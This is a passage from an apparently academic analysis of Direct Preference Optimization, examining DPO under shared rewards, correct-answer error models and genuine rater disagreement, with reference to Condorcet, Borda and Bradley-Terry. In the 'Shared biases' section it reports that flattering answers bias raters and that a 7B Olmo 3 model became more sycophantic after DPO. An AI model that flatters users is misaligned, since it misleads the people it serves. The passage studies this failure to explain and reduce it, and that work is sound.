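Several of DPO's failures arise only when raters want different things. Much work on alignment instead makes the ground-truth assumption that one fixed standard of quality underlies all the labels and that disagreement is error. Whether DPO works under this assumption depends on what kind of errors raters make, so this section covers three cases.

- Shared reward: all raters judge by the same reward, and their errors follow the Bradley-Terry model.
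- Correct answer, other errors: one response really is better, but raters err in some other pattern, or make the same mistake together.
- No common standard: raters want different things, and no response is better in any absolute sense.

*Optimal Group Decisions* (Young, 1994) distinguishes two explanations for why opinions differ. The "relativist" view is that people have different values, and the "rationalist" view is that people misperceive the right answer. The eighteenth-century founders of voting theory were rationalists, while modern social choice theory is mostly relativist.

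The meaning of "ground truth" varies between papers. Mohri and Zhong say they assume a ground truth, but their formulas count errors against the raters' labels, so the correct response is whichever one most raters pick. If most raters share a mistake, a model trained with a consistent loss will learn that mistake.

### A shared reward

Suppose all raters share a reward r, the policy can express any distribution, and labels are unlimited. DPO then recovers r no matter which pairs the developers compared, as long as the comparisons link all the responses.

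1. As Gopalan and colleagues showed, minimising the DPO loss means minimising a sum over pairs of n × KL( p(y over y'), σ(u) ), where u is y's lead over y' in implicit reward and n is the number of comparisons.
2. Under the Bradley-Terry model, p(y over y') is σ(r(y) − r(y')), so each term is zero only if u equals r(y) − r(y').
3. The RLHF optimum has the right lead on every pair, so all the terms are zero at once and the counts do not matter.
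4. Any other policy with the lowest loss must also have the right lead on every compared pair. If a chain of compared pairs connects two responses, adding up the leads along the chain gives the lead of one over the other. The implicit reward therefore equals r up to a constant.

For example, suppose A, B and C have rewards 2, 1 and 0, and raters compare A with B a million times, B with C a thousand times, and A with C never. DPO still learns that A's reward is 2 higher than C's. *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, 2020) proves that the link between responses in step 4 is exactly the condition for a unique best fit.

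The voting-theory criticisms then no longer apply. As explained earlier, the Borda order and the majority order both follow the rewards under Bradley-Terry, whatever mix of responses the developers sampled, so the population's majorities cannot form a cycle. Without a penalty, the Nash equilibrium always gives the response with the highest reward, as DPO does when beta falls to zero. A copy of a response gets the original's score and leaves the other scores unchanged, because extra comparisons do not change the fit. An even vote means that both responses bring equal benefit, so it cannot hide a minority with stronger preferences.

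Near-copies are harmless only if raters compare two responses at a time. When raters choose from a longer list, near-copies can still split votes, as "cat" and "feline" did earlier, because a rater who overrates one will probably overrate the other.

### What a shared reward leaves unsolved

DPO lowered the average reward of Gopalan and colleagues' one-parameter policy from 1 to 0.895, even though their example assumed a shared reward, Bradley-Terry labels and unlimited data. Responses that nobody compared also remain a problem, because the fit gives no information about them.

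Limited data matter more than the derivation suggests. If two responses differ by 0.1 in reward, raters prefer the better one 52.5% of the time, and it takes about 1,100 labels for the majority to be right with 95% probability. Choosing the worse response would lower the reward by only 0.1. A more serious problem is that the scores may have no finite best fit. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that one exists only if, within each group of responses linked by comparisons, a chain of wins leads from every response to every other. Most preference datasets have one label on one pair per prompt, so the loser has no wins and the best fit puts an infinite gap between the two scores.

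With one label per prompt, a model can learn a reward only by applying what it learns on one prompt to others, so its scores for different prompts must share parameters. The guarantee holds for an unrestricted policy, which would learn nothing useful from such data. A real network can learn from it, but the guarantee applies only if the network can represent the true reward.

The problem with loss consistency also remains, in a milder form. Mohri and Zhong's negative theorem relies on a pair of responses on which all raters agree, which Bradley-Terry noise with finite rewards rules out. If two responses differ by g in reward, ordering them wrongly adds 2σ(g) − 1 to the ranking error, or about g/2 when g is small. For near-synonyms with rewards 0.01 apart, that is half a percentage point. The theorem is more worrying when similar-looking responses, such as two proofs that differ by a minus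 sign, differ greatly in quality, because a model may have to score them almost equally. The examples in which a lower loss came with a lower win rate also assumed a shared reward, so that criticism still applies.

### Voting as a search for the truth

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet studied voting as a way to find correct answers. His jury theorem assumes two options, one of them correct, and voters who each choose correctly with probability p, independently. It applies to DPO when raters compare just two responses, because the fit then favours the one preferred in more labels. The table gives the chance that the majority is right.

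| Chance that one rater is right | 1 rater | 11 raters | 101 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.16 |

*Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that, if each rater's probability p of being right is above one half, the majority's accuracy rises with the number of raters and approaches 1. Adding two raters to an odd-sized panel changes the verdict only if one vote decided it and both new raters vote against it. Such a change is p/(1 − p) times as likely to be from wrong to right as from right to wrong. This ratio is 1.5 when p is 0.6, so larger panels do better, and 0.82 when p is 0.45, so they do worse.

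Unanimity is weaker evidence than it may seem. Suppose twelve jurors, each right 60% of the time, all vote to convict. If guilt and innocence were equally likely before the trial, the chance that the defendant is innocent is about one in 131, because twelve correct votes are only about 130 times as likely as twelve wrong ones. Young puts this chance at less than one in 50,000, but that is the chance that all twelve jurors would be wrong about an innocent defendant.

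### Three or more answers

With more than two options, Condorcet assumed that each voter judges each pair correctly with the same probability p, however far apart the two options are. The probability of a set of votes, given a true ranking, is then proportional to p/(1 − p) raised to the number of votes that agree with the ranking. The most likely ranking is the one that agrees with the most votes.

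Young works through Condorcet's example of 60 voters, relabelled here, in which 33 prefer A to B, 42 prefer B to C, and 35 prefer C to A. The ranking B, C, A agrees with 104 of the 180 pairwise votes, more than any other ranking. The Borda counts are 69 for B, 58 for A and 53 for C, so if all pairs are sampled equally, DPO returns B, A, C, which agrees with only 94 votes. If voters are right 60% of the time, B, C, A is 58 times as likely as DPO's ranking, though both put B first.

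Finding the best answer is a different task from finding the best ranking, and Borda can be better at it. Condorcet thought that an option that beats every other by majority is the most likely to be best. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, points out that this is not always true, and that the Borda rule sometimes gives a sharper estimate. The three-colour vote is an example if we treat the colours as three answers to a factual question. Two voters rank them red, green, blue and three rank them blue, red, green. Let x be p/(1 − p), and suppose that all six rankings are equally likely beforehand.

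- Red comes first in two rankings, which agree with 10 and 9 of the 15 pairwise votes. The chance that red is best is therefore proportional to x¹⁰ + x⁹.
- The two rankings with blue first agree with 11 and 6 votes, which gives x¹¹ + x⁶.

Red is more likely to be the best answer if p is below about 0.59, and blue is if p is above it. At 0.55, red has a 44% chance of being best and blue has 40%. At 0.7, blue has 62% and red has 37%. DPO's choice of red is therefore right if the votes are judgments by people who do only slightly better than chance, although it looked like a failure when the votes expressed tastes.

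Conitzer and Sandholm asked the reverse question in 2005, starting from a voting rule and looking for a pattern of errors that would make it the best estimator. *Preference Functions That Score Rankings and Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Conitzer, Rognlie and Xia) gives simpler proofs of the 2005 results. If voters err independently and in the same way, such a pattern exists for the Borda count but not for Copeland, the rule DPO applies to majority-vote labels. If an optimal estimator returns the same ranking for two separate groups of voters, it must also return that ranking for the groups combined, and Copeland does not always do so. Real raters may not err in the pattern Borda needs, so this does not show that Borda suits them.

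A rule can also work well without being optimal. *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?* (Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah, 2015) analyses how many votes a rule needs to find the true ranking when voters err as Condorcet assumed. For every rule that returns the majority order whenever there is one, as Copeland does, the number grows only with the logarithm of the number of options, and no rule can improve on logarithmic growth. Counting first choices needs exponentially many votes. With unlimited labels, DPO also finds the true order, because under Condorcet's assumptions the better of two answers beats any third answer more often than the worse one does.

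### Errors that depend on the pair

DPO can rank responses wrongly even when the majority of raters is right about each pair. In an example from Noothigattu and colleagues, A beats B by 3 votes to 2, A beats C by 3 to 2, and B beats C by 10 to 1. The Bradley-Terry fit gives B a score of 0.32, A 0 and C −1.26, so B comes first instead of A.

Even when one answer is objectively best, DPO could easily rank another first. Suppose that A is the best of three proofs, and that B and C are two versions of a different proof, with an obvious slip in C. Raters spot the slip almost every time but find it hard to compare the two approaches, so only small majorities prefer A to B and A to C. Counting majority wins would put A first. DPO would put B first however many labels it had, because B's large win over C raises B's score. When Noothigattu and colleagues drew the three majorities at random, each between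 50% and 100%, the fit contradicted a consistent majority order in 16.6% of cases. Real majorities are not random in this way, so this figure does not estimate how often DPO makes the mistake.

Other departures from Bradley-Terry are less harmful. Suppose all raters assign rewards of 2, 1 and 0 to responses A, B and C, but half have a sharpness of 3 and half have 0.2. Raters then prefer A to B and B to C 75% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, those two rates would imply that they prefer A to C 90% of the time, but they do so only 80% of the time. DPO gets the reward gaps wrong but the order right, because every rater is more likely to pick the better response when the gap is larger.

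If there is a correct answer, DPO wastes information by giving every label the same weight. For independent voters choosing between two options, Young reports that the best weight is log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the voter's accuracy. A rater who is right 90% of the time should count 5.4 times as much as one who is right 60% of the time.

### Shared biases

The jury theorem requires raters to err independently. Suppose that answer A is correct but blunt, with a quality of 1, and answer B is wrong but flattering, with a quality of 0. If the flattery adds 1.5 to every rater's opinion of B, a single label favours A 38% of the time, the majority of 11 labels 20% of the time, and the majority of 101 labels 0.5% of the time. With few labels the model might learn the right answer by luck, but more labels make this less likely.

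The derivation for a shared reward also applies here, but the reward DPO recovers is quality plus bias. With a uniform reference, DPO gives A a probability of 0.38 at a beta of 1 and 0.007 at a beta of 0.1. The labels fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, so the triangle-curl is zero and the loss on new labels is as low as it can be. Detecting the bias therefore takes outside information, such as tests that run the code or an expert who checks the claims.

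Dai and Fleisig say that sycophantic text and long outputs, for example, can bias raters' preferences. Bias can also arise without raters. Half of Olmo 3's pairs had no judge, so a habit of the larger model could pass into the training signal unchecked. This may be one reason the 7-billion-parameter model became more sycophantic after DPO.

Raters may also share a mistake on some prompts only. Suppose each rater is right 90% of the time on three quarters of prompts and 30% of the time on the rest, which are trick questions. One rater is then right 75% of the time overall. A panel of 101 such raters gets nearly all the ordinary prompts right and nearly all the trick questions wrong, so its majority is also right about 75% of the time. If the errors were independent, the majority would almost always be right. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that adding voters cannot remove this error when shared circumstances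 sometimes make the whole group less accurate than chance. If they never do, the majority still converges to the truth, but more slowly. At a correlation of 0.1 between voters, the vote share of a thousand voters is about as reliable as that of ten independent ones.

Correlated errors also make unanimous mistakes far more common. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, all 14 are wrong about once in 20 million questions. With a correlation of 0.2 between the hidden variables that determine their answers, this happens about once in 2,000 questions, and with a correlation of 0.5, about once in 67. The advisers are synthetic, but the result is a warning to developers who treat agreement among automated judges built from similar models as confirmation.

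One remedy is to ask raters to predict how others will vote, as well as to vote themselves. *Surprisingly Popular Voting for Concentric Rank-Order Models* (2024) studies a rule that does this and favours the answer that is more popular than predicted. Suppose that 35% of raters see through the flattery and choose A, and that they expect only 30% of raters to agree with them. The other 65% expect just 10% to choose A. The average prediction is 17%, and the rule picks A because its true share is about twice that. The rule can therefore find the correct answer when the experts are a minority, but only if the predictions reflect their knowledge. DPO's loss doesn't use predictions, so developers would have to apply the rule first and train on the results.

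### Why raters disagree

The best evidence on which case applies comes from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which examined two datasets with several human labels per pair. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs with three to five. Raters disagreed on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. Some raters strongly preferred one response while others strongly preferred the other in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. The public version of HelpSteer2 omits the pairs with high disagreement.

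The researchers read samples of the disagreements and sorted them by cause. The table shows the main causes. The columns add up to more than 100% because a disagreement can have several causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mainly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
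| Whether to refuse for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| How to refuse | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The researchers conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than annotation errors, which probably overstates the case. Bradley-Terry noise would cause the most disagreement on close pairs, and leaving out pairs with only slight preferences removes many of those pairs. They also inferred the causes from the responses without asking the raters. Two people who disagree about a long answer may want different lengths, or one of them may not have read to the end.

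Shirali and colleagues suggest collecting two labels from the same person, which would be a more direct test. But even if people agree with themselves more than with others, they may differ only in how carefully they judge.

Still, the findings are strong evidence against a shared reward as a general description of preference data, and reward models trained on that assumption handle disagreement badly. Zhang and colleagues trained a Bradley-Terry reward model on MultiPref's majority labels. On pairs that most raters called a tie, it gave the higher-scored response a 66% chance of winning on average, compared with 79% on pairs where no rater opposed the majority. Training on every individual label lowered these figures to 58% and 67%. The model's predictions were also nearly as confident on pairs that divided raters as on pairs where they agreed.

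Which case applies therefore depends on the task. For arithmetic, code and simple factual questions, raters want the same thing and, with enough time, mostly recognise it, so a shared reward is a fair approximation. In these tasks, though, a test or a reference answer can often replace the raters. Halpern and colleagues note that methods that treat disagreement as noise have succeeded where raters largely agree.

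Raters are more likely to make the same errors on questions with a correct answer when they cannot check what they read, as with long proofs, medical advice or persuasive arguments about facts. They agree about the aim, which Young takes as the condition for Condorcet's approach, but they may all be misled by the same confident tone. People mostly lack a common standard for length, format, fiction, politics and which requests are acceptable. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that judgments of offensive language vary with the rater's background.

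Ambiguous prompts don't fit neatly into any of the three cases, because each reading may have its own correct answer. Asking the user what they meant would resolve the disagreement, while collecting more labels would only measure which reading is more common.

A single response can also cause several kinds of disagreement. Raters may differ over a medical answer's length because of taste, miss a wrong dose because they don't know the correct one, and all be too impressed by its tone. Each label combines these effects, so developers cannot assign a whole dataset to one case.

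### Which criticisms apply in each case

In the table, "holds" means the criticism applies except in special cases, "fails" means the problem cannot arise, and "depends" means whether the criticism applies depends on how raters err or what they want. Every row except the one on few labels assumes unlimited labels. Raters can share a bias even without a common standard, since they may choose answers they would reject on reflection.

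| Criticism of DPO | Shared reward | Correct answer, other errors | No common standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A loss close to the lowest in a restricted class can come with a wrong ranking | holds | holds | holds |
| A restricted policy can end up worse than the reference | holds | holds | holds |
| Responses that nobody compared can gain probability | holds | holds | holds |
| Few labels per pair give unreliable or infinite scores | holds | holds | holds |
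| The Bradley-Terry model misdescribes choices | fails | depends | holds |
| Majority preferences can form a cycle | fails | depends | depends |
| Sampling and near-copies change the ranking | fails | depends | holds |
| The ranking can contradict a consistent majority order | fails | depends | depends |
| The result reflects a voting rule that nobody chose | fails | depends | holds |
| Labels hide how much people benefit | fails | depends | holds |
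| More labels entrench a shared bias | fails | depends | depends |
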